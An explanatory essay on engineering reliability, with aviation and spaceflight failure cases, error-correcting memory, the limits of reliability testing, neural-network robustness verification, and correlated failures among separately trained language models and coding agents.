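A. D. S. Carter, a specialist in mechanical reliability, described these overlapping curves with two numbers. Write σ_L and σ_S for the standard deviations of load and strength, which measure how widely each varies. Then

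safety margin = (mean strength − mean load) / √(σ_S² + σ_L²)

loading roughness = σ_L / √(σ_S² + σ_L²)

*Loading roughness* runs from 0 to 1. It is near 0 when loads are nearly constant and parts vary in strength, and near 1 when parts are nearly identical and loads vary widely.

If load and strength are both normally distributed, the probability that one part fails under one load depends only on the safety margin. At a margin of 3, it is 0.00135 however rough the loading is. But roughness matters a great deal for a pair, because both copies face the same load and only their strengths can differ. The correlation between their margins of survival equals the square of the loading roughness. The table compares adding a second copy with adding a filter that measures loads perfectly and diverts the heaviest 1.3%.

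| Loading roughness | One part fails | With the filter | With a second copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (smooth) | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.9 (rough) | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |

Under smooth loading, most failures happen because a part is unusually weak, and its copy is unlikely to be weak too. The copy makes failure 300 times rarer, while the filter prevents only about a tenth of failures. Under rough loading, most failures happen because a load is unusually heavy. The filter then makes failure about 15 times rarer, compared with about 3.5 times for the copy. PTC's *Product Rule* describes the extreme case, in which two equally strong items suffer the same shock in transit and probably break together. *A load-capacity interference model for common-mode failures in 1-out-of-2* (Lewis, 2001) applies the same theory to joint failures in duplicated systems over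 time.

Loads often vary more than parts do. In *Probabilistic Structural Integrity*, Zentuti, Booker and colleagues (2018) compiled typical figures for how much engineering quantities vary and suggested, citing Carter, that controlling loads and the service environment may improve reliability more than controlling materials and manufacture. This supports using filters such as relief valves and surge arresters for many mechanical and electrical parts. But they also point out that designers have limited control over loads and often lack data about them early in a project. The reliability calculation depends most on the heaviest loads and the weakest parts, which are rare and therefore the hardest to measure.

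### What a filter needs and how it fails

A filter must detect a harsh demand before it reaches the component. This is easiest when a single measurement separates harsh demands from ordinary ones, as voltage does for a surge arrester, and hardest when each part of a demand is harmless and only the combination is dangerous. The rules NATS added to its message switch, for example, had to detect a particular arrangement of waypoints, which the engineers knew about only because it had already stopped the converter.

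The filter also needs somewhere safe to send what it diverts. An electrical surge can go to earth, and a doubtful flight plan can go to a person who handles it by hand. An aircraft engine has no such alternative, because cutting off its fuel stops it.

The harsh demands that a filter misses may not be typical. In the first example, the missed 5% break the component half the time, like other harsh demands. If they always break it, the failure rate rises from 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁵. A designer therefore can't work out how much danger remains from the 95% catch rate alone. Identical copies behind the filter all receive the demands it misses.

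A filter can also reject harmless demands. Suppose the filter in the first example wrongly diverts 1% of ordinary demands. Ordinary demands are so common that about 91% of the demands it diverts would be harmless. This matters little if the alternative route is safe, but the alternative can also fail. People who type in flight plans by hand make mistakes, and a shutdown can itself be dangerous. With no false rejections, the filter would beat a second copy if fewer than 23% of diverted demands ended in failure. With 1% false rejections, that limit falls to about 2%, because the filter diverts more than ten times as many demands.

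A filter that reacts to the first strange reading will reject many brief, harmless disturbances, but while a filter waits for confirmation, the component has only bad data, old data or none. How long the filter should wait depends on how quickly the component can do harm.

Finally, the filter itself can fail and block the path. The filter in the first example prevents 4.75 failures in every 10,000 demands. If it breaks and stops a good demand once in every 2,000 demands, it causes five failures in every 10,000, so the system would fail less often without it. When two copies of the component share one filter, a blockage stops both.

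### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The movement threw most people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and 12 of the injuries were serious. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), explains how false data had passed a rule meant to reject it.

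Three units supplied the aircraft's flight control computers with data, including its angle of attack. The computers compared the three angles 25 times a second. For most kinds of data they used the median (the middle value), so a wild reading from one unit had little effect. Airbus did not use the median for angle of attack because two of the three sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, and the median would be wrong even though the left sensor was correct. The computers instead averaged the left sensor with one of the right-hand sensors, and Airbus added a filter to protect that average.

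The filter had two timers. If either of the averaged readings strayed too far from the median, the computer ignored both and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the stray reading lasted more than one second, the computer rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computer accepted the next pair of readings without the usual comparison with the median.

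This arrangement could handle a sudden permanent error, a gradual drift or a single short spike, but not two short spikes if the second was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. The first spike was too short for the computer to reject the unit, and the second arrived when the computer was not checking. On the Qantas flight, one unit sent readings of 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2.3. The average was about 26 degrees, high enough to activate the stall protection. The computers moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10 degrees to push the nose down. For nearly two seconds the captain's attempt to pull up had no effect.

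Duplicating the computer did not help. Each of the three main flight control computers had a command channel and a channel that checked it. Different teams had written the software for the two channels, but both worked from the same specification, which contained the flawed rule. The checking channel detected a discrepancy because the two channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, and another computer took over control of the elevators. Less than three minutes later, more spikes caused a second, smaller dive while that computer was in control.

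For this fault, a simple vote among the sensors would have been better than the filter, because the other two units were working normally and the median of the three angles would have stayed near the correct value. In a sideslip, however, the vote might have selected the wrong reading. Airbus had also known that the computers would reject the one correct sensor if the other two failed similarly at the same time, but considered this extremely improbable.

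The filter's overall record was good. As far as the ATSB knew, the flaw had made an aircraft pitch down only once in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That rate, about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, was within the certification limit for an accident of this severity. The units had produced this type of fault only three times in over 128 million hours of operation. Airbus's reviews, simulations and tests had missed the flaw, and the ATSB found that the company had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. Airbus then redesigned the rule.

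The decision rule favours a filter here because every computer would respond to the same pattern in the same way. But the designers also had to consider the order and timing of bad readings, since testing the filter with one spike at a time would have revealed no fault.

### British Airways 38

British Airways flight 38, a Boeing 777 from Beijing, was approaching Heathrow on 17 January 2008 when both engines lost power. The aircraft landed about 330 metres short of the runway. According to AeroSafety World (2010), one of the 136 passengers was seriously injured, and the aircraft was beyond economic repair.

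The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) concluded in its *Report on the accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport* (2010) that ice had restricted the fuel supply. Jet fuel naturally contains a little water, and ice had built up inside the fuel system while the engines drew fuel slowly for hours on the long, cold flight. The ice then came loose and collected on each engine's fuel–oil heat exchanger, which uses hot oil to warm the incoming fuel. The right engine lost power at a height of 720 feet, and the left engine lost power seven seconds later.

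The two engines are very unlikely to have failed within seven seconds of each other by coincidence. If each engine failed by chance once in 100,000 hours, the probability of the second failing within seven seconds of the first would be about 1 in 50 million. The engines had separate heat exchangers, but cold fuel had flowed to both for the same number of hours, and both needed more fuel at the same moment.

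The same kind of failure can affect only one engine. In November 2008 another 777, operated by Delta Air Lines, lost power in one engine over Montana after ice collected in the same kind of device. It landed safely in Atlanta, according to a news report reposted in PPRuNe's *BA038 (B777) Thread*. In the rule's terms, c was high but below 1. Two events are too few to estimate c, but they show that a second engine can still be worth having against a demand that sometimes disables both.

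Because the failures were concentrated on one kind of demand, the rule suggests adding a filter before adding a third engine. But nobody had recognised the danger that the filter would have needed to detect. The heat exchangers met the certification requirements, which did not cover a sudden release of soft ice because regulators did not know about the risk. A filter would also have needed a safe way to deal with the ice. Shutting off icy fuel would have stopped the engines, and at 720 feet the crew had no time to wait for the ice to melt.

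The heat exchanger is also an example of blockage. It warmed the fuel upstream of the engine, but enough ice could cover it and cut off the flow. The remedies therefore had to come from the last row of the rule's table. The AAIB recommended a form of hardening, in which Boeing and the engine's manufacturer, Rolls-Royce, would develop changes to stop ice from restricting fuel at the exchanger. It also asked regulators to review their requirements so that future fuel systems would tolerate a sudden release of ice. While engineers worked on the design, operators had a temporary procedure, developed after the Heathrow accident, which the Delta crew used.

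### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without any command from the crew while in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. France's accident investigators, the BEA, reported in their preliminary notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. They added that it probably happened while one *elevator aileron computer* (ELAC) was taking over from another. ELACs control the elevators and ailerons, which make the aircraft pitch and roll.

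Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that it had analyzed the event and found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. It asked airlines to take immediate precautions. AeroMorning reported that the weakness affected one type of computer, the ELAC B, when it ran software version L104. The ELAC B with earlier software and a newer type of computer were both unaffected. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also describes a susceptibility that a software update had introduced.

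ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) put the number of affected aircraft at around 6,000. On newer aircraft, engineers could restore the earlier software in a few hours, but some older ones needed different hardware. EASA's emergency order required the change before an aircraft's next flight after 29 November, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work.

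EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced that order on 22 July 2026. It keeps the ban on the affected computers but now lets airlines fit later approved versions as well as the older software. It also requires changes to the flight manuals of affected aircraft. The directive describes the worst case as an uncommanded elevator movement that could overload the aircraft's structure. It calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation.

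The US investigation had not established the cause by August 2026. According to the NTSB's account, as reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports, Airbus identified the software's design as a possible contributing factor in a preliminary assessment, and the investigation is still in progress. Investigators have examined the computers at Thales, the company that developed them, and sent other parts to their manufacturers for testing. Airbus has found that radiation can corrupt the computer's data, but this does not establish that radiation caused the JetBlue event.

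### Protecting data against flipped bits

A high-energy particle that strikes a computer chip can change a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Engineers call this a *single event upset*. It usually does no permanent damage, but the changed bit may be part of a stored airspeed or elevator position. The ATSB considered whether such a strike triggered the faulty data on the Qantas flight, but did not have enough evidence to decide.

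Shielding the chip is an input filter, since it stops some particles before they arrive, but it has limited use in an airliner. Many upsets at cruising altitude come from fast neutrons, which pass easily through thin metal, and enough material to stop most of them would be too heavy to carry. Using chips designed to resist radiation is a form of hardening. Daniels (2026), an engineer who has worked on safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that satellites often use such chips but airliners do not. The reason is that these chips are bigger, heavier and slower than ordinary ones and need more power.

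Airliners typically use *error-correcting memory*, which stores extra bits that allow the computer to find and correct a changed bit. The Hamming code, one of the simplest methods, can protect four bits of data with three check bits. The check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4 of the seven, and the data bits occupy the rest. The first check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in its group even. If the bit in position 6 changes, the second and third checks fail. Adding the positions of their check bits, 2 and 4, gives 6, the position of the error.

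The method can repair only one changed bit. If the bits in positions 3 and 5 both change, the same two checks fail as for an error in position 6, so the computer changes that bit too, adding a third error. Many memories use an extra check bit to detect double errors, but they still can't repair them. Daniels points out that error-correcting memory also doesn't protect data in the processor, such as the numbers it is working on, which are held in small stores called registers.

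Programmers can protect data by storing it three times. Daniels describes doing this for the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, where his team kept three copies of each critical item, one with every bit inverted. If one copy changed, the software could detect the difference and restore the value from the other two. Inverting one copy adds some diversity. If a fault set a whole block of memory to zero, the two normal copies would agree on zero, but the inverted copy would represent a different value. Storing three copies triples the memory needed, so programmers normally reserve this method for critical data. It can't correct a wrong calculation, because the software would store the wrong answer three times.

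Daniels therefore considers redundancy between whole computers the main protection. A majority vote discards the answer from a channel that a particle has disturbed. This fits the decision rule, because a particle that hits one computer does not normally affect another a metre away.

Solar storms make this less certain because they raise the upset rate for every computer at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two computers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an upset in a quiet hour and a 1 in 100 chance in a stormy one, and that one hour in 1,000 is stormy. A given computer then suffers an upset in 2 × 10⁻⁵ of hours, and both do in 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. Double upsets are 250 times as common as they would be if upsets were independent, but still 200 times less common than upsets in a given computer. Filtering out every stormy hour would only halve the rate for one computer. Duplication is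 much better than the filter in this example because the second computer still works in 99% of stormy hours.

The calculation assumes that the system detects the bad computer and switches to the good one before any harm occurs. Without further details from Airbus, Daniels can only guess that the new A320 software added a function that the other channels did not check and that lacked enough protection of its own, such as triplicated data. If he is right, a third computer would not have prevented the upset unless it had also checked the new function.

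## Why analysis and testing can disagree about fragility

To choose between a filter, a second copy and removal, a designer needs to know how a component responds to each kind of demand. Engineers can calculate the response from a model, which is called analysis, or test real components. Analysis covers every demand the model describes, including those too rare or dangerous to test, but it is wrong wherever the model is wrong. Testing reveals flaws in the real component that are missing from the model, but only under the demands tested.

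Analysts need measurements to build their models, and testers need some theory of how a week in a laboratory compares with ten years in service. When the results disagree, the model may be wrong, the test may be flawed, or the two may describe different conditions.

### Calculating a capacity for earthquakes

Nobody can shake a whole nuclear power station until it breaks, so engineers calculate much of its fragility to earthquakes. They often measure severity by the peak acceleration of the ground, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The acceleration at which a component fails is its capacity, A, and the usual model is

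A = A_m × ε_R × ε_U

A_m is the *median capacity*, the best estimate of the acceleration at which failure and survival are equally likely. The other two terms are random factors with a median of 1. *Randomness*, ε_R, covers differences between earthquakes with the same peak acceleration. One may break a pump that another leaves intact because it lasts longer or shakes at a different frequency. *Uncertainty*, ε_U, covers what engineers don't know about the pump, such as the exact strength of its anchor bolts. Better data can reduce uncertainty but not randomness.

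The symbols β_R and β_U measure the spread of these factors on a logarithmic scale. A β of 0.3 means that the factor typically raises the capacity by about 35% or lowers it by about 26%. Uncertainty turns the single fragility curve into a family of curves, one for each level of confidence Q:

P(failure at acceleration a) = Φ[(ln(a / A_m) + β_U × Φ⁻¹(Q)) / β_R]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The analyst has confidence Q that the true probability of failure is no higher than this.

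Engineers often summarise the family by the *high confidence of low probability of failure* (HCLPF) capacity. This is the acceleration at which they are 95% confident that the component has no more than a 5% chance of failing:

HCLPF = A_m × exp(−1.65(β_R + β_U))

A normally distributed quantity falls more than 1.65 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time. The formula makes this allowance once for randomness and once for uncertainty. For an invented pump with a median capacity of 1.2 g, β_R = 0.25 and β_U = 0.35,

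HCLPF = 1.2 × exp(−1.65 × 0.60) = 0.45 g

| Peak ground acceleration | Chance of failure, best estimate | Chance of failure, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 g | 0.004% | 5% |
| 0.8 g | 5% | 75% |
| 1.2 g | 50% | 99% |

At 0.45 g the cautious figure is over 1,000 times the best estimate, entirely because of uncertainty about the pump. If tests on the bolts reduced β_U to 0.15 without changing the median, the HCLPF capacity would rise to 0.62 g, even though the pump would be no stronger. A few tests of a model's most uncertain quantity can therefore be very valuable.

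However, β_U includes only the uncertainties that analysts have thought of. If a brick wall beside the pump collapses at 0.3 g and crushes it, the pump will fail well below 0.45 g, even if the calculation for the pump itself is correct. Some early industry studies also relied mainly on expert judgement for these numbers. The assumed shape of the distributions matters most at low accelerations, where engineers have few failures to check it against. Together, such uncertainties can spread the estimated probability of core damage at a plant over a factor of 1,000 or more.

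### What a run of passes can show

Testers face a different problem, because a component that never fails gives them little to measure. If it fails with probability p on each demand, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

After n tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Even the 15 million flight plans that the UK's converter handled before it failed would have supported only a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 5 million.

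The bound holds only if the component doesn't change and faces the same mix of demands in use as in testing. If one demand in 1,000 is harsh, a run of 1,000 randomly chosen tests has a 37% chance of including no harsh demands. Testing harsh demands separately avoids this. If the component passes 300 of those tests in a row, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of harsh demands break it.

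In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center applied this reasoning to the strictest targets in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight computer whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A computer that just met this target would average about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testing 10,000 computers at once would reduce the expected wait for a failure to 114 years. A target of one failure in a billion hours is ten times less strict, but by the 3/n rule, showing that a computer meets it would still take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

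Finding and fixing faults, then extrapolating the improvement, may not save enough time to make testing practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as programmers removed six bugs. They fitted a line to the logarithms of the failure rates and extended it to the target rate. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates depend on the generous assumption that the trend continues far beyond the data.

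The difficulty depends heavily on how often a system receives inputs. The table lists Butler and Finelli's expected test times for the same ten-hour target, assuming each input takes a tenth of a second to test.

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

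Testing could therefore show that a system that acts once a month meets even this target. Butler and Finelli doubted that this would help much in practice, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check each answer. A flight control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, and its designers can't do much to lower that rate.

Redundancy doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose one version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million. If engineers ran both versions for 100 years, they would have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. If they then assumed that versions fail independently, they would underestimate the failure rate of a three-version voting group by a factor of more than 300.

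Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a lower reliability target or give up measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". Standards have not fully resolved the conflict. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

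By this argument, engineers cannot confirm by testing that a system meets an extreme reliability target, but a test can still show that it falls short. Two failures in 52,000 flight hours were enough to discredit Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery. Engineers who rely on analysis for their highest reliability claims therefore have a strong reason to investigate any measurement that contradicts the analysis.

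### The Space Shuttle's booster joint

The steel cases of the Space Shuttle's booster rockets came in segments. At each joint, a lip on one segment fitted into a groove on the next, and two rubber O-rings sealed the gap. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, calculated that the pressure at ignition would push the metal surfaces together and squeeze the rings more tightly.

In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a steel motor case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The steel was strong enough, but instruments attached to a port between the O-rings showed that the joint opened. Arnold Thompson, a Thiokol supervisor, later recalled a gap of up to 0.052 inches (1.3 millimetres).

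The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that Thiokol's engineers did not believe this would cause significant problems, and that they scheduled no further tests of how the gap behaved. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reacted very differently, and one of them, Leon Ray, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Later tests on another structure gave more accurate measurements and showed that the backup ring could come away from its seat.

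Each side continued to cite its own measurements. In 1982 a Thiokol engineer argued that the second ring would stay seated, because the parts had moved only 0.030 inches in a test of a new, lighter case. That year Marshall's management accepted that the second ring stopped working as a backup once pressure reached about 40% of the expected maximum. NASA reclassified the joint as a single point of failure, but many managers still counted on the second ring. In August 1985 Thiokol planned a "referee" test, acceptable to both organisations, to measure how far the joint opened. It was unfinished when Challenger broke up on 28 January 1986, more than eight years after the first measurement. The Commission attributed the loss to a failure in the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster.

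Thiokol's analysis was wrong about the gap, but the tests were also flawed. Thiokol fired its test motors horizontally, and NASA did not require it to set them up as they would be in flight. Three ground firings at joint temperatures of 40, 45 and 49°F (4 to 9°C) had left the rings undamaged, which could have reassured anyone worried about cold. When the two organisations argued about the backup ring in 1982 and 1983, they considered only the joint's geometry and did not account for rubber springing back more slowly in the cold.

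Earlier flights also suggested that cold made O-ring damage more likely. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. The night before Challenger's last launch, managers looked only at flights with damage and saw no pattern. Temperature may not explain the whole difference, because all four cold flights took place after NASA raised the pressure of a leak check, a change the Commission linked to more frequent damage. But the joint temperature for Challenger's last launch was 31°F (−1°C), far below the previous minimum of 53°F.

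Another calculation had been wrong. Thiokol first calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of rubber from a ring, just under the 0.095 inches that a laboratory test had shown to be tolerable. A newer version of the model lowered the maximum to 0.070 inches, but on a flight in April 1985, a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches. NASA and Thiokol kept flying, partly because earlier flights had survived erosion. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. By the 3/n rule, 24 flights without losing a Shuttle could show only that the chance of a loss was below about 12% per flight, and only if the 25th faced similar conditions.

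### Europa Clipper's transistors

On NASA's Europa Clipper, alarming test results led engineers to further tests and analysis that supported launching the spacecraft as built. The mission is to make 49 close passes of Jupiter's moon Europa, where the planet's magnetic field traps intense radiation. An electronics vault shields most of the sensitive parts. NASA (2021) expected a total dose of 150 kilorads inside the vault and applied a safety factor of two, so it aimed to use parts that could withstand

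150 × 2 = 300 kilorads

Europa Clipper's radiation-hardened transistors (MOSFETs) were rated for 100 to 300 kilorads. On 1 May 2024, five months before launch, the project learned that similar transistors had failed. Pappalardo and Larson (2024) explain in *Europa Clipper Mission Update to CAPS* that those parts had passed the vendor's radiation tests, then failed a test that delivered the dose at a high rate, so the conflict began between two tests. NASA (2024) thought the industry had not known about the phenomenon, and described it as a gap in the standard method for qualifying batches of transistors.

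NASA's tests confirmed that some transistors failed at lower radiation doses than expected. But a transistor can lose some performance and still do its job in a particular circuit, so the tests did not show that the spacecraft would fail. The project identified about 1,500 of these transistors in 200 uses. Over four months, engineers tested transistors at high, medium and low dose rates, reviewed each use, and estimated how likely it was to fail during the mission.

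Timing turned out to be important. The spacecraft will receive most of its damage during about one day of each 21-day orbit, and the transistors can partly recover during the rest through *annealing*, which happens faster when they are warmer. A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each pass adds one unit of damage, and a fraction f of all existing damage remains when the next pass begins. After many passes, the peak approaches

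1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f)

If each pass adds one unit of damage and half the accumulated damage remains by the next pass, the peak never exceeds two units. If 90% remains, the peak reaches almost ten units after 49 passes, and with no recovery it reaches 49. A rating based only on total dose leaves out this difference, and a laboratory test that delivers the dose quickly gives the part little time to recover.

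The project concluded that the risk to its planned science was acceptably low. According to Pappalardo and Larson, it made two changes. Heaters would warm the electronics of two instruments after each pass, and the radios would be on for less time near closest approach. SpaceNews reported that the project manager, Jordan Evans, said at a briefing that all the circuits had enough margin. The spacecraft launched on 14 October 2024.

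In *End-run around radiation* (2025), the space journalist David called the launch arguably "a fingers-crossed undertaking". NASA had strong reasons to launch, since the spacecraft was finished and the mission will cost about $5.2 billion. Engineers could not reproduce four years of passes near Jupiter on Earth. The spacecraft will not arrive until April 2030, so its success so far does not show how the transistors will perform there. The decision was still much better supported than the Shuttle's, because the engineers tested the condition in dispute and checked every affected circuit before launch, while Thiokol and NASA flew for years without settling how far the joint opened.

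### Proofs and attacks on neural networks

A *neural network* is a component that combines its inputs in many simple numerical steps, using weights set during training. A network that recognises road signs may give a wrong answer after changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice. To define robustness precisely, engineers choose an image and a set of permitted changes, such as altering the brightness of every pixel by up to 1%. The network is robust on that image if no permitted change makes it give a wrong answer.

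Engineers can analyse a network's fragility with a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove that no harmful change to an image exists, or test it with an *attack*, a program that searches for such a change. A proof shows that the network is robust on that image, and a successful attack shows that it isn't. If neither program succeeds, engineers still don't know whether the network is robust on that image.

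A very small network shows how this happens. It has one input, x, which may vary between −1 and 1, and it gives the right answer whenever its score is positive:

a = max(0, x + 1)

b = max(0, x)

score = 0.5 + a − b

A fast verifier computes the range of each step separately. It finds that a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so the score can't be lower than 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. Because this bound is negative, the verifier can't prove the network robust. An attack that tries many values of x finds no score below 0.5. The worst possible score therefore lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

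The verifier's bound is too pessimistic because a is 0 only when x is −1 and b is 1 only when x is 1, so the two can't happen together. Splitting the problem at x = 0 tightens the bound. For negative x, b is always 0 and a is at least 0, so the score is at least 0.5. For positive x, a is at least 1 and b is at most 1, so the score is again at least 0.5. The network is robust, and the verifier's bound now equals the attack's best result.

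Splitting takes a lot of computation in larger networks because each split can double the number of cases. If 50 steps each need splitting, there could be 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a million billion. Good verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but they may still run out of time.

Together, the two methods give a range for the share of test images on which a network is robust. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, a verifier proves the network robust on 420 and an attack finds errors on 310. The other 270 are undecided, so the true share lies between 42% and 69%. Engineers can narrow the range by training networks to be easier to verify, though this often makes them less accurate on ordinary images. Both ends of the range must come from the same network and the same permitted changes, so the gap between the best proven result on a public benchmark and another network's best result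 under attack doesn't measure the uncertainty about either network.

### Searches that miss and proofs that don't hold

An attack may find nothing because it searches poorly. Many attacks follow the *gradient*, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. Suppose a designer adds a step that rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels. A very small change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A larger change, still within the permitted limit, could move several pixels to the next level and produce a wrong answer. An attacker who ignores the rounding step when calculating the gradient may find that change quickly.

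Engineers can check for this by allowing the attack to make much larger changes. With no limit, it could replace a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign, so a competent attack should succeed on every image. If it still fails, the search is probably flawed. Engineers should also try attacks that don't use gradients and attacks designed to defeat the network's particular defences.

Random testing is an especially weak search for this purpose. Suppose testers try a million random changes to one image and none causes an error. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95% confident that fewer than three in a million permitted changes cause an error. That bound may be adequate if the changes come from dust or camera noise. It offers little assurance against an attacker who can choose the input, because one harmful change is enough and the attacker can use it every time.

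Proofs can fail for other reasons. Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, while the network runs on a computer that keeps only a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent the small difference. The order of the same three numbers then changes the answer:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

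Rounding errors are usually tiny, but a network's answer can depend on whether a score is just above or just below zero. If the proof's margin is smaller than the possible rounding error, the running network may give the wrong answer on an input that the verifier marked as safe. The verifier's calculations can also contain rounding errors.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and by allowing for every order in which the computer might do the calculation. Its proof then covers the program that actually runs, but only for the changes somebody specified. A proof about small changes in brightness, for example, doesn't apply to a sign partly covered by snow.

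### Finding the source of a disagreement

When analysis and testing disagree, engineers should look for an assumption in the model that the test did not satisfy, or a condition in service that nobody tested. They can then measure something for which the competing explanations predict different results. For Thiokol's booster joint, that was the size of the gap under pressure, measured in a way both organisations accepted. For Europa Clipper, it was how transistors respond to the same dose at different rates. Averaging the conflicting results is rarely sensible. If Thiokol had averaged a result showing the joint closing with one showing it opening, it would have described a joint that hardly moves, which neither its analysis nor its test supported.

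Until they have that measurement, it is more cautious to use the lower estimate of strength. This can be expensive, and a false alarm may delay a good design. However, the team that wants to proceed should have to explain the unfavourable result, since otherwise it can leave the disagreement unresolved until the launch date forces a decision. Requiring the deciding test before the equipment was next used would have prevented the Shuttle's eight-year dispute from continuing while it flew.

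The disagreement also affects which protection to choose. In the previous section's first example, a filter that diverts 95% of harsh demands easily outperformed a second copy because those demands caused 98% of failures. If the 98% figure came from an analysis but the share in tests was 20%, the filter might leave 81% of failures and the copy only about 10%. A designer who can't yet tell which figure is right may do better to use both the filter and the copy, or to remove the harsh demands at their source, which would work even if no one knew exactly how the component responds to them.

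## Copies, voters and monitors around learned components

Engineers can surround a component with other protections even when they cannot establish how fragile it is. This is attractive for a learned component, because nobody can read its logic and correct the faulty line. But a second copy of a trained network has the same weights, so it gives the same wrong answer to the same input. Redundancy therefore requires a separately trained network or a check that works in another way.

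### Why separate models share mistakes

According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), separately trained models may have much in common, including their training data, their ancestry (both may descend from one earlier model), their training methods, and the tools and prompts around them. Buying the second model from another vendor changes the training methods and may change the ancestry, but it may do little about the data, because vendors train on much of the same public text and code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable to attack. The models differed little in how often their programs were vulnerable, and they made broadly the same errors.

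Some inputs are also hard for every model, whatever its origin. Eckhardt and Lee proved for ordinary programs that this alone is enough to make failures coincide.

Rules for independent checking are often about organisations. The software verification standard IEEE 1012 defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation from the developer. Ghanem points out that two companies could be separate in all three ways and still license the same model. The alternative is to measure each pair of builder and checker directly, by comparing how often the checker misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. Suppose a model reviewing code misses 10% of flaws that other people planted but 30% of those that the builder's model wrote. Three times as many flaws then escape the pair as would if their errors were independent.

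Ghanem hypothesizes that models from one family will fail together when they write software, defend it and test it, but says researchers have not yet measured this across all three jobs. Researchers have measured a simpler case, in which several models write the same program.

### Forty-eight interceptor programs

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can run tools and correct their own work. The study combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, gave each the original specification, and asked each for one program. Forty-eight programs passed the original entry test of 200 random cases. Of the other 21 configurations, 12 never produced the required file, five produced programs that crashed immediately,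 and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer.

The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If each program had failed independently at its own rate, this would have happened on about 115.

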